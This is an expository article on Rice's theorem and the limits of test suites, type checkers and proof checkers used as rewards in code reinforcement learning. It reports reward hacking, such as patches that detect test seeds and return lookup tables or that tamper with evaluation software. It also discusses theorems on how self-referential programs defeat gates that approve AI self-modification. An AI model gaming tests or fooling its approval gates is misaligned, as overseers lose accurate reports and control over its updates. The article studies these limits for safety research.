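# Undecidability of program correctness and the limits of code verifiers as rewards

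## Programs, specifications and checkers

Program verification is the task of deciding whether a computer program does what it should. Programmers do much of this with other programs, such as test suites, type checkers and proof checkers. AI developers now also use these tools to train language models to write code, rewarding a model when a tool approves its program. All such tools are limited by Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953. It is a result in computability theory, the study of which problems algorithms can solve, and it shows that no algorithm can approve every correct program in a general programming language and reject every incorrect one. This limit matters more in training than in ordinary programming, because training pushes a model towards whatever the tool approves, including incorrect programs approved by mistake.

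Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. The model being trained is called the policy, and mathematically it is a probability distribution over the programs it might write for a given task. In each round the policy writes a program, a checker returns a verdict on it, and the training software turns the verdict into a number, the code reward. An update then makes programs like the high-scoring ones more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a well-known case in which the laboratory sampled 16 answers to each question, scored code by running it against predefined test cases, and raised the probability of answers that scored above their group's average. The reward function can be very short. A minimal version in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) copies the program and its tests into a temporary folder, runs them, and returns 1 if the tests pass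 and 0 if they fail or if three seconds run out.

### Correct programs

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. It can be a formula, or a reference program whose answers the submitted program must match. Take the specification "return the square of n", where n may be any whole number from 0 upwards, and five programs that someone might submit for it:

- *Multiply* returns n × n.
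- *Add-up* starts from zero and adds n to a running total n times.
- *Double* returns n + n.
- *Table* stores the squares of 0 to 9 and returns 0 for any larger n.
- *Stall* returns n × n when n is even and loops forever when n is odd.

A program is correct if it halts and meets the specification on every allowed input. *Multiply* and *Add-up* are both correct, although their code has little in common. *Double* is right only for 0 and 2, and *Table* only for inputs up to 9. *Stall* never returns a wrong answer, but it is incorrect because half the time it returns nothing.

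*Stall* and *Multiply* differ in what computer scientists call partial and total correctness. A program is partially correct if it is right whenever it halts, and totally correct if it also always halts. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare wrote a specification as two assertions, one about the variables before the program runs and one about them afterwards. The second has to hold only "provided that the program successfully terminates". His worked example is a program that divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y. Assuming only that neither number is negative, Hoare proved that the quotient and remainder are correct when the program ends. If y is 0, the program subtracts zero forever, and the theorem still holds because the program never reaches an end state. For the same reason, a program that loops forever on every input is partially correct for any specification.

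Manna and Pnueli (1973), in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*, extended Hoare's method to cover halting. Their loop rule requires a quantity that shrinks with each pass and cannot shrink forever. In *Add-up*, one such quantity is the number of additions left. From here on, "correct" without a qualifier means totally correct, since that is what someone who orders a squaring program expects.

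The specification for squaring is complete, but specifications for real tasks can be incomplete or wrong. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports training tasks whose instructions pointed to private Slack discussions, and others whose tests required a typographical error as the expected output. A checker that applies such a specification perfectly can still reward the wrong thing. This gap between the specification and what people want is separate from the problem that computability theory raises, which remains even when the specification is perfect.

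### Sound, complete and exact checkers

A checker is an algorithm that always halts and either accepts or rejects a submitted program. In practice it must halt because a training run cannot wait forever for a reward. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) requires the same of any automated gate, such as a test suite, reward model or automated reviewer, that decides whether an AI agent may modify itself.

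A checker is sound if it never accepts an incorrect program and complete if it never rejects a correct one. An exact checker is both, so it accepts all correct programs and no others. Neither property is enough on its own, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. The table lists the four possible outcomes and classifies three familiar checkers by the errors they make against a full specification such as squaring.

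| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct program** | Right verdict | Error, which a complete checker never makes. Time-limited test suites, type checkers and proof checkers all make it. |
| **Incorrect program** | Error, which a sound checker never makes. Test suites and type checkers make it. | Right verdict |

The literature has no settled names for the two errors. The Qwen Team uses "false positive" to mean an incorrect program that passes. The University of Washington's *CSE341, Fall 2011, Lecture 18 Summary* (2011) uses it to mean a harmless program that fails, because the checker there tests for bugs as a medical test does for disease.

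**Test suites.** Suppose the suite for squaring runs a program on 0 to 9 and compares its answers with the correct squares. It accepts *Table*, so it is unsound. With a trillion added as an input, the suite would reject *Table*. But if each test has a three-second limit, it would also reject *Add-up*, which needs a trillion additions, so the suite would be incomplete. Without the time limit, the suite would accept *Add-up*, but *Stall* would keep it running forever on input 1. A checker must always return a verdict, so the suite would no longer be a checker.

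Real test suites often accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bug reports from open-source projects with tests for each fix, and had a language model write patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug. On 22.4% of the tasks, at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix. With a stronger model, the figure was 57.8%. A patch that behaves differently is not always wrong, but the difference appeared on an input described in the bug report in 8.2% of tasks with the first model and 21.8% with the stronger one. Rajan also cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks in the same collection, which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them reject correct solutions.

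**Type checkers.** A type checker reads a program before it runs and rejects it if, say, it might divide a number by a word. The University of Washington notes define soundness and completeness relative to the particular misbehaviour a checker is meant to prevent. By that definition, the type systems of modern languages are sound and incomplete. The language ML, for example, requires both branches of a conditional to have the same type, so it would reject a squaring program that returns n × n when n is at least 0 and the word "hi" otherwise, even though n is never below 0. Judged against the squaring specification, the same checker is also unsound, because it accepts *Double*, which has valid types but does not meet the specification. The notes point out that no type system can detect that a programmer used addition but meant subtraction unless it has a full specification.

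**Proof checkers.** A proof checker takes a program together with a proof that it meets the specification, and checks the proof. If the checker's logic is sound and its own code is correct, it never accepts an incorrect program, but it does reject correct programs submitted without an adequate proof. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain how some verifiers build part of the proof themselves. Such a verifier turns the program and specification into proof obligations, which are logical statements that it must prove before it certifies the program, and passes them to an automatic solver. The solver often needs hints. For *Add-up*, the hint would be that after i rounds the total equals i × n. Without that statement attached to the loop, the verifier cannot connect the additions to the square, and it rejects a correct program. Of the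 500 verified Python programs that Ma and colleagues used, 257 had hints in their reference proofs, and the verifier proved the other 243 without hints.

### Decidable questions

A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if some algorithm always halts and answers it correctly in every case. "Does the program's text contain a multiplication sign?" is decidable, because an algorithm can read the whole text. "Does the program return 9 on input 3 within a thousand steps?" is also decidable, because an algorithm can run the program for up to a thousand steps and check the result. An exact checker for a specification exists if and only if the question "is this program correct?" is decidable for that specification. This is demanding because the checker must judge every program correctly, not just those like *Multiply*, which is easily seen to square its input.

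For some questions, an algorithm can confirm one answer but not the other. One example is whether every answer that a squaring program returns is correct. An algorithm can search for a wrong answer by running the program for one step on input 0, then for two steps on inputs 0 and 1, then for three steps on inputs 0, 1 and 2, and so on, so that an endless run on one input doesn't block the others. With *Double*, the search soon finds that the program returns 2 on input 1, and the algorithm can report that the program is wrong. With *Multiply*, the search never ends, and even a billion right answers don't rule out a wrong one later. This procedure can therefore confirm a "no" but never a "yes". Computability theorists call a question co-semidecidable when some algorithm can confirm every "no" in this way.

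*Stall* is harder still. It returns no wrong answer to find, and at every moment its run on input 1 looks like that of a slow program about to finish. So for total correctness, running programs does not confirm every "no" either.

Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception for functions with finitely many inputs, which can be proved correct by trying them all. If the squaring specification allowed only the inputs 0 to 9, ten tests would be enough to check any program known to halt, and *Table* would be a correct program. But a finite set of inputs can still be too large to test. Dijkstra's example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. It has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and he estimated that testing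 them all, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns more reward while getting worse at the task the reward was meant to measure. Suppose the checker is the suite with ten tests, and a policy at first writes *Multiply* in 30% of its attempts and *Double* in the rest. The average reward is 0.3, and 30% of the programs are correct. After more training, the policy writes *Table* in 90% of its attempts and *Multiply* in 10%. The average reward rises to 1, but the share of correct programs falls to 10%.

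The reward doesn't prevent this, since *Table* and *Multiply* receive the same reward. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) make the general point that when the reward is acceptance alone, the training objective depends only on how often the checker accepts, regardless of how many accepted programs are correct. The direction in which a policy drifts depends on the policy. It may well drift towards correct programs, but the reward doesn't guarantee that.

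Programs like *Table* occur in practice. Rajan examined programs written by an AI agent that developers had selected as training data because they passed their tests. Of 873 that could be compared with the reference fix, a language model acting as reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. One of these detected the random seeds that the test used and returned answers from a table written for the purpose.

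Researchers define "reward hacking" differently. Moya and colleagues call every accepted wrong answer a hack. The Qwen Team reserves the term for cases in which the agent actively exploits a leak, such as fetching the official fix from the internet. An automated review in *The Verification Horizon* flagged tampering with the evaluation software in 8.25% of one model's runs. Engineers can greatly reduce leaks and tampering by sealing off the tests and the network. *Table* would still work, because it needs only a good guess at which inputs the suite will try.

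Developers once had more confidence in rewards of this kind. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described rule-based checks, including test cases for code, as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". The introduction to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (November 2026) still assumes that "in mathematics and code the verifier is exact". For code, this is true only if the task is just to pass the tests.

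Newer models seem to cheat less. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. These rates describe particular policies on particular tasks and don't show whether the rewards used to train those policies can still be exploited. Rajan's stronger attacker found exploits in more than twice as many tasks as the weaker one, even though the tests were the same.

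If no exact checker exists for arbitrary programs, every code reward in a general language relies on a checker that is wrong about some program. Such a reward may not be open to gaming, because a sound checker errs only by rejecting correct programs, which may be harmless. The limit also may not apply if a trainer accepts only certain programs, allows only certain inputs, caps the running time or requires a proof. Whether a code reward can be impossible to game, and what those restrictions rule out, depends first on which checking problems are undecidable.

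## A grader for arbitrary programs: Rice's theorem and program equivalence

An exact checker for squaring would read any program, always halt, and accept the program if and only if it returns n × n for every whole number n ≥ 0. No such checker exists for programs written in a language that can express every algorithm, such as Python or C if we ignore the memory limits of real machines. Anyone who had one could use it to decide which programs halt, and no algorithm can do that.

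### The halting problem

The halting problem is the question of whether a program M, started on an input w, ever stops. Running M can confirm that it stops but not that it runs forever. Alan Turing's 1936 work showed that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every M and w.

Suppose that an algorithm *Halts* took any program and any input and always reported correctly whether the program stops. A programmer could then write *Contrary*, whose input p is the text of a program:

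```
Contrary(p):
    if Halts(p, p) reports "stops", loop forever
    otherwise, stop
```

When *Contrary* runs on its own text, it loops forever if *Halts* reports that it stops, and stops if *Halts* reports that it loops forever. *Halts* is wrong either way, so no such algorithm exists. According to course notes from Queen's University, nobody can implement *Halts* in C or any other programming language now in use.

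### From halting to squaring

Take any program M and any input w, and write both into the text of a new program:

```
Wait(n):
    run M on w and discard the result
    return n × n
```

*Wait* is correct exactly when M halts on w. If M halts on w, *Wait* reaches its last line and returns the square for every n. If M runs forever on w, *Wait* never returns anything.

An exact checker for squaring would let anyone solve the halting problem. Given M and w, they would write the text of *Wait* and submit it to the checker, without running M or *Wait*. Acceptance would mean that M halts on w, and rejection that it runs forever. Writing the text and checking it would both always finish, so this method would always give the right answer. No method can do that, so the exact checker doesn't exist.

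For example, let M check the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. The version of *Wait* built from this M squares its input if and only if the conjecture is false. An exact checker for a beginner's exercise would settle Goldbach's conjecture, along with any other conjecture that a program could refute by searching for a counterexample.

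*Wait* is incorrect only when it fails to halt, which might suggest that endless loops cause all the trouble. A different construction shows that they don't:

```
Lapse(n):
    run M on w for at most n steps
    if M has halted by then, return n × n + 1
    otherwise, return n × n
```

*Lapse* halts on every input. If M halts on w after a million steps, *Lapse* returns the correct square for every n below a million and a wrong answer from then on. If M never halts on w, *Lapse* is always right. So *Lapse* is correct exactly when M never halts on w, and no checker can be exact, even if it is only given programs that always halt. The same example covers partial correctness, since partial and total correctness are the same for programs that always halt.

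### Rice's theorem

The argument about *Wait* depends very little on squaring. Rice (1953) proved a general result in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, most of which came from his doctoral thesis at Syracuse University. In its usual modern form, Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide whether a program has a given property if that property is both semantic and non-trivial.

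A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes. Two programs that halt on the same inputs and give the same outputs must either both have the property or both lack it. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

To prove the theorem, take any such property and suppose that a program that loops forever on every input lacks it. Some program B has the property, because it is non-trivial. Change the last line of *Wait* so that it runs B on n and returns the result. If M halts on w, the new program computes what B computes, so it has the property. If M runs forever, the new program computes the same as the endless loop, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore decide the halting problem. If the endless loop has the property, the same argument works with a program B that lacks it and with the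 two answers swapped.

The theorem needs both conditions. "The text contains a multiplication sign" is not semantic, since *Multiply* has this property and *Add-up* lacks it although they compute the same function. "Returns 9 on input 3 within a thousand steps" isn't semantic either, because a slow program can compute the same function as a fast one. Both properties are decidable. A trivial property is decidable too, by an algorithm that gives the same answer for every program.

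Correctness against a specification of inputs and outputs is undecidable whenever at least one program meets the specification. A program that loops forever fails every such specification, because a correct program must halt. Some programs are therefore correct and others are not, which makes correctness non-trivial, so Rice's theorem applies. Even "return any number" has no exact checker, since a program meets it exactly when it halts on every input. If no program can meet the specification, as with "report whether a given program halts", a checker that rejects everything is exact.

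Rice's own version concerned the set of numbers a program outputs, not the function it computes. He concluded that no general method can obtain any information about that set from the program, and he showed that his result holds even if every program is known to halt on every input. For functions, the same guarantee helps a little. "Returns 9 on input 3" becomes decidable, because an algorithm can run the program and wait for the answer. But as *Lapse* shows, the guarantee doesn't make correctness on infinitely many inputs decidable.

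### Matching a reference program

A trainer may supply a reference program instead of a formula and ask for another program that does the same thing. Two programs are equivalent if they halt on the same inputs and give the same output on each of those inputs. If the reference is *Multiply*, being equivalent to it is a semantic property by definition, and the property is non-trivial because *Multiply* has it and *Double* lacks it. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is equivalent to *Multiply*. An algorithm that decided equivalence for arbitrary pairs of programs would also decide it for pairs that include *Multiply*, so no such algorithm exists either.

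Software testers have dealt with this problem since the 1970s. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and counts how many mutants the test suite distinguishes from the original. Some mutants are equivalent to the original, so no test can expose them. *Using Constraints to Detect Equivalent Mutants* (Offutt and Pan, 1994) gives the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, I and J. It sets its result, Min, to I, then changes Min to J if J is less than I. One mutant compares J with Min instead of with I. Since Min and I are equal at that point, the change has no effect.

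In the programs that Offutt and Pan studied, 9.1% of the mutants were equivalent to the original. People do not recognise equivalent mutants reliably. In an experiment that Offutt and Pan recount, two programmers examined 50 mutants of each of four programs and judged only about 80% correctly. Automatic detection was even weaker at the time. An earlier tool based on compiler optimisations had found about 10% of the equivalent mutants in 15 programs. Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin proved in 1982 that equivalence is undecidable even for mutants, which differ from the original program by a single edit.

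Meta's engineers now use language models to write tests that catch particular mutants. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) accepts that some equivalent mutants will always get through the filters, one of which is a language model that looks for them. This hardly affects the engineers, who review only the finished tests. If a test gives different results on the original and the mutant, the two cannot be equivalent, so an undetected equivalent mutant only wastes computing time on a search for a test that cannot exist.

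### Infinitely many errors

Every checker for squaring makes infinitely many errors. Suppose that a sound checker wrongly rejected only 50 correct programs. A programmer could list those 50 and build a new checker that accepts any program on the list and otherwise returns the old checker's verdict. The new checker would be exact, which is impossible. The same argument works for any finite number, so every sound checker rejects infinitely many correct programs. Likewise, every complete checker accepts infinitely many incorrect programs, since otherwise a list of programs to reject would make it exact. A checker that is neither sound nor complete also makes infinitely many errors in total, but it may make more of one kind than the other.

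It doesn't matter if nobody knows which 50 programs to list, because Rice's theorem rules out the existence of an exact checker, not merely our ability to find one.

Some of the correct programs that the sound checker rejects may differ only trivially. Adding different comments to one program, for example, produces infinitely many texts, and a checker that ignored comments would treat them all alike. But no rule of this kind can remove all the errors, because any algorithm that recognises every wrongly rejected program must also accept some incorrect ones. Otherwise, accepting those programs as well would make the sound checker exact, which is impossible.

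A checker makes infinitely many errors on the versions of *Wait* alone. A sound checker could run M for a million steps and accept *Wait* if M halts by then, but it would reject every correct *Wait* whose M takes longer. Raising the limit to a billion steps would let it accept some of these programs, but it would still reject infinitely many others. A complete checker has to accept *Wait* whenever M halts, so it also accepts infinitely many versions in which M never does. The University of Bristol's course notes, *Rice’s theorem*, explain in the same way why practical static analysers, which look for errors in a program's text without running it, miss some errors or report some that aren't there.

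Many verifiers answer "true" or "don't know" instead of "accept" or "reject", which lets them decline to judge hard cases. In 2018, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato proved a version of Rice's theorem for such verifiers in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*. They define a verifier as an algorithm that always halts and, given a program and an assertion about it, answers "true" or "don't know". A sound verifier is precise if it answers "true" whenever the assertion holds.

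Their theorem covers assertions about what programs compute. It applies to sound verifiers that satisfy two further conditions:

- For every program, the verifier can prove at least one assertion.
- Whenever the verifier proves an assertion, it also proves every available assertion that follows from it.

Such a verifier is precise if and only if each assertion is true of all programs or of none. A precise verifier answers "don't know" only when the assertion is false, so its "don't know" amounts to a "no". It would then decide a semantic property, which must be trivial by Rice's theorem. This argument doesn't depend on the two conditions, which exclude verifiers that answer "don't know" even about assertions that hold for every program. Declining to judge avoids false claims of correctness but still leaves some correct programs without a "true". If only a "true" gets a reward, those programs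 get the same reward as incorrect ones.

Cousot and colleagues also prove that there is no best sound verifier for non-trivial assertions of this kind. If a verifier fails to prove a true assertion about some program, a programmer can add that case, and the new verifier is still sound and proves strictly more. Developers can therefore keep improving a sound verifier indefinitely without ever making it complete.

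### Tests that would establish correctness

One wrong answer proves a program incorrect, as with *Double*, but an incorrect program can still pass every test in a finite suite. For any suite chosen in advance, some version of *Table* stores the squares of exactly the suite's inputs and returns 0 for everything else.

A tester who first reads the program can do better. Seeing that *Table* stores the squares of 0 to 9, the tester would try 10. But no algorithm can do this for every program that always halts, choosing finitely many inputs such that the program is correct if it passes on all of them. If such an algorithm existed, we could give it the text of *Lapse*, run *Lapse* on the chosen inputs, and learn from the results whether M ever halts on w.

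A sufficient set of tests exists for every program. If the program is wrong, the set needs only one input on which it fails. If the program is correct, any set is sufficient, since there is no error to miss. But nobody can choose a sufficient set in every case without already knowing whether the program is correct.

Researchers looked for a way to choose such tests in the 1970s. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, trace the search to John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart, who in 1975 set two requirements for a test criterion, the rule that determines when a set of tests is thorough enough. The criterion should be reliable, so that a program that passes one thorough set passes them all. It should also be valid, so that every error in a program is revealed by some thorough set. If a criterion meets both requirements, any program that passes a thorough set is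 correct. In 1976 William Howden showed that no computable criterion meets both.

Testing researchers then turned to criteria that are merely useful, such as requiring the tests to execute every line of the program. *Table* can pass a suite that meets this requirement. Input 3 exercises the stored squares, and a test expecting 0 on input 0 passes even if the program gets that answer from its line for unknown inputs. Zhu and colleagues wrote in their survey that the exact relationship between such criteria and the correctness of the programs that pass remained unclear.

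Budd and Angluin (1982) examined two meanings of "sufficient tests", which Bergadano and Gunetti define in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning* (1996). A test set is reliable for a program if passing it implies that the program is equivalent to a given correct program. It is adequate if it distinguishes the program from every non-equivalent member of a given set of alternatives. Adequate tests need no known correct program, but they establish correctness only if the alternatives include a correct program.

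As Offutt and Pan report, Budd and Angluin proved that an algorithm for generating adequate tests exists if and only if an algorithm for deciding equivalence exists, and that in general neither does. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) had already given a short argument that an algorithm for generating adequate tests could be used to decide equivalence. To check whether a program is equivalent to one of the alternatives, one generates adequate tests and runs both programs on them. The programs are equivalent exactly when their answers agree on every test.

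Bergadano and Gunetti's test generator looks for an alternative program that agrees with the original on all the tests so far, then searches for an input on which the two differ and adds that input to the suite. If the two are equivalent, this search would never end, so the generator needs a rule for when to drop the alternative. Given a way to decide equivalence and a finite set of alternatives, the procedure always finishes with adequate tests. The implementation instead stops the search after a time limit, so it can drop an alternative that differs from the original only on some input it never tried.

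*Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification*, a 1976 technical report from Virginia Tech, proves that if two programs both belong to a known finite set, finitely many inputs are enough to determine whether they are equivalent. The expected number of inputs grows at most with the logarithm of the size of the set. Such inputs exist because there are only finitely many pairs of programs to tell apart, but finding them still requires knowing which pairs differ.

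Budd and colleagues settled for the weaker conclusion that a program which passes its tests is either correct or "pathological", meaning that no competent programmer who understood the task would have written it. Their method assumes that competent programmers make only small mistakes, so some program close to the submitted one is correct. That assumption is reasonable for a person trying to square a number, but much less safe for a policy rewarded only for passing the tests, because *Table* earns the full reward and is not a slightly mistaken version of *Multiply*.

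### Which answers an algorithm can confirm

Some undecidable questions are harder than others. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks them by how many alternations of "for every" and "there is" it takes to state them in terms of something decidable. A program M halts on input w if there is a number of steps t within which it stops. This takes one "there is", so the halting problem is at level Σ₁. A program that always halts squares numbers correctly if, for every n, it returns n × n. This takes one "for every", so the question is at level Π₁. If the program may not halt, it is correct if for every n there is a t such that it returns n × n within t steps. This takes a "for every" followed by a "there is", so the question is at level Π₂.

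| Question | Level | Can an algorithm confirm every "yes"? | Can an algorithm confirm every "no"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does M halt on w? | Σ₁ | Yes, by running M | No |
| Does this always-halting program square every input? | Π₁ | No | Yes, by finding a wrong answer |
| Does this arbitrary program halt and square every input? | Π₂ | No | No |

Each question in the table is as hard as any other question at its level. Equivalence follows the same pattern. It is at Π₁ for two programs that always halt and at Π₂ for two arbitrary programs.

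*Wait* and *Lapse* account for the "no" entries. No algorithm can confirm every case in which M runs forever. If one could, running it alongside M until one of them finished would decide the halting problem. *Lapse* is correct exactly when M runs forever, so an algorithm that confirmed every correct program would confirm those cases. *Wait* is incorrect exactly when M runs forever, so an algorithm that confirmed every incorrect program would confirm them too. If all programs must halt, *Wait* is no longer always allowed, and an algorithm can confirm every incorrect program. *Lapse* is still allowed, so no algorithm can confirm every correct program. Rice had proved a similar result for sets of outputs, showing that whatever the set, no algorithm can list all the programs that produce it.

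Correctness is much harder to decide for arbitrary programs than for programs that always halt. A device that answered every halting question could decide whether an always-halting program is correct, by determining whether a search for a wrong answer would ever stop. Even this device could not decide correctness for arbitrary programs.

### Particular programs

Particular programs can still be proved correct. *Multiply* is obviously correct, and a short induction on the running total proves that *Add-up* is too. Rice noted that there would be "special methods for particular functions". For any single program, either a checker that accepts everything or one that rejects everything gives the right verdict. Undecidability arises only when one algorithm has to judge infinitely many programs.

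Even then, whether tests can establish equivalence depends on the class of programs. Budd and colleagues studied a small class of LISP programs that can only take their input apart and pair up the pieces. If every item in the input is different, the output shows where each piece came from. One such input is enough to distinguish a program from every non-equivalent program in the class, provided that the program returns a result on it and never rejoins two pieces it has just separated. In a general language, no finite number of tests can do this.

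A checker's task also becomes easier if the submitter supplies more information. Cousot and colleagues compare two tasks about running a program on input 0. Checking that the program halts within a stated number of steps is decidable, because a verifier can run it for that long. Finding the exact number of steps, or reporting that the program never halts, would solve the halting problem. A policy that submitted the number with its program would leave the checker only the decidable task, and a proof of correctness can do the same for other properties.

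Rice's theorem also does not give an error rate. A checker that is wrong about infinitely many programs may be right about every program that a particular policy writes, or wrong about most of them. The argument from lists does not identify a program that a given checker misjudges, but a program that runs the checker on its own text can be one.

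## A program that consults its own judge

Every checker for squaring misjudges the following program, which anyone who has the checker's text can write:

```
Flip(n):
    c = "the text of the checker"
    t = "the text of Flip, with a gap in place of each quotation"
    s = t with quoted copies of c and t put into its gaps
    run c on s
    if c accepts, return n × n + 1
    if c rejects, return n × n
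```

The variable s holds the full text of *Flip*, so *Flip* runs the checker on itself. *Flip* always halts because a checker always halts. If the checker accepts, *Flip* returns a wrong answer for every n, and the checker has accepted an incorrect program. If the checker rejects, *Flip* returns the right square for every n, and the checker has rejected a correct program.

*Flip* can produce its own text without storing a complete copy, which would need to contain another copy, and so on without end. Instead, t has gaps where the two quotations stand, and filling them produces the whole text, including the quotations. Programmers use the same trick to write quines, which are programs that print their own source code.

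### The recursion theorem

Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this trick works in general. His recursion theorem states that for any algorithm f that turns program texts into program texts, some program e computes the same function as f(e). One such e reconstructs its own text as *Flip* does, applies f to that text, and runs the resulting program on its input. For *Flip*, f takes a text and returns a program that squares correctly if and only if the checker rejects that text.

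The recursion theorem also gives a short proof of Rice's theorem. Suppose an algorithm decides a semantic property that program A has and program B lacks. The recursion theorem guarantees a program that runs the algorithm on its own text, then behaves like B if the answer is "has the property" and like A if the answer is "lacks it". The algorithm is wrong about this program either way.

### Gates that approve updates

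Moser and colleagues apply this construction to AI agents that propose changes to themselves. In their model an agent is a program p, and a proposed update is another program q. The score J(p) is 1 if p outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 if it outputs anything else or never halts. The update is a strict improvement if J(q) > J(p). A gate reads p and q, always halts, and accepts or rejects the update.

They prove (Theorem 1) that no gate accepts all strict improvements and nothing else. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. By the recursion theorem, there is a program q that runs the gate on p and q and outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. If the gate accepts, q scores 0 and is not an improvement on p. If the gate rejects, q scores 1 and the gate has rejected an improvement.

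The score is deliberately simple, but the proof works for any score that depends only on what a program computes and that ranks some program above another. Rice's theorem is similarly general.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 nearly restates Rice's theorem. Once p is fixed, "scores higher than p" is a non-trivial semantic property of q, so no algorithm decides it. The argument from lists in the previous section shows that a sound checker rejects infinitely many correct programs, but it doesn't identify any of them. Moser and colleagues add a specific example, *Flip*, which is built from the gate's code.

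Developers cannot solve the problem by adding *Flip* to a list of exceptions. The addition changes the checker's text, and the new checker misjudges a new version of *Flip* built from the new text.

A complete checker errs by accepting *Flip*, which makes *Flip* incorrect, while a sound checker errs by rejecting it, which makes it correct. Anyone who knows that the checker is sound can work out that *Flip* is correct without running either program, but the checker itself can never accept it.

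Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, used this construction to show that no algorithm can identify viruses exactly. His example is a program that runs the virus detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector reports that it is harmless. He also applied the idea to program equivalence, using two programs, P1 and P2, that each run a supposed equivalence checker on the pair. If the checker reports that they are equivalent, P1 prints 1 and P2 prints 0. If it reports that they are not, neither prints anything, so they behave identically. A checker that compares submissions with a reference program can therefore fail in the same way.

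### Choosing from a list

A trainer might only need to find one good program among many proposals, rather than get a verdict on every program. Moser and colleagues model this with a searcher, an algorithm that receives the current agent p and the code that generates a list of proposals. The searcher must always halt and return either a program from the list or "none". It is sound if every program it returns is an improvement, and weakly complete if it never returns "none" when the list contains an improvement.

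Their Theorem 2 shows that this is impossible too, although it looks easier than judging each program and Rice's theorem doesn't directly rule it out. Let p again be a program that outputs 0. The recursion theorem makes it possible to write a list whose first entry, q, runs the searcher on the code that generates that same list, and whose other entries are all p. The program q outputs 0 if the searcher picks q, and 1 otherwise.

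If the searcher picks q, then q outputs 0 and is no improvement. Picking p is no improvement either. If the searcher answers "none", then q outputs 1, so the searcher has missed an improvement. The searcher fails even though the list contains only two different programs and it can read the code that produced them.

This argument depends on requiring the searcher to halt. If the current agent is known to score 0, a searcher allowed to run forever could run all the proposals in parallel and return the first one that outputs 1, so it would find an improvement whenever there was one. On the list above it would never finish, because q cannot output anything until the searcher finishes, and the searcher cannot finish until q outputs 1. Moser and colleagues get a searcher that always halts by capping running time and the number of proposals, but its guarantees then apply only to a score measured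 under the same cap.

### Random, hidden and changing gates

Real gates are often less predictable than the one in Theorem 1. For example, a test suite may draw its inputs at random, so *Flip* could not compute the verdict in advance. Moser and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that no randomized gate can give the right verdict with probability at least 2/3 on every pair of programs.

The proof turns a random gate into an ordinary one. The random gate halts on every sequence of coin tosses, so it has only finitely many possible runs on a given pair. An algorithm can try them all and calculate the exact probability of acceptance. If the random gate were right at least 2/3 of the time, a new gate that accepted whenever this probability was 1/2 or more would always be right, which Theorem 1 rules out. A version of *Flip* can do the same calculation and then act against the more likely verdict,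 so the random gate is wrong about that program at least half the time.

Hiding the gate's code prevents an outsider from writing *Flip*, but the program still exists and the gate is still wrong about it. Moser and colleagues therefore regard secrecy as a defence against particular attackers, not as a way to make a gate exact. The defence also weakens with use, since a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its past verdicts, and each reward gives a policy in training this kind of information. However, predicting the gate is less reliable than having its code, because a program that consults an imperfect copy is certain to fool the real gate only when the two agree.

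Some gates change over time, perhaps because they remember earlier submissions. In any given state, such a gate behaves like a fixed gate, so by Theorem 1 there is a program that it misjudges, though each state may need a different program. Dividing the work among several AI agents doesn't prevent such errors either, because a single program can simulate a proposer, a reviewer and the messages between them.

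The theorems apply only to algorithms, so they do not cover a gate that relies on a person's judgment. They also do not establish whether a person would judge any better.

### Programs of limited length

A language model's answers have a maximum length, so it can write only finitely many programs. A table listing the correct ones would be an exact checker, and neither Rice's theorem nor Theorem 1 rules out such a table. One could argue that undecidability is therefore irrelevant to training.

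*Flip* shows that a short checker cannot replace the table. *Flip* contains the checker's text once, and the rest of it has a fixed length k that doesn't depend on the checker, provided that quoting a text in the language adds only a fixed length. Suppose a checker is exact on all programs up to length L. Since the checker misjudges *Flip*, *Flip* must be longer than L, so the checker must be longer than L − k.

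Gregory Chaitin's *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* gives a similar argument about halting. Suppose a program of N bits contains a procedure that decides which programs halt. The program applies the procedure to all programs of up to 100 × N bits, runs those that halt, and outputs the smallest positive integer that none of them outputs. But the program is N bits long, so it is one of the programs it tested, and it outputs an integer that none of them can output. The procedure must therefore fail on some program of up to 100 × N bits.

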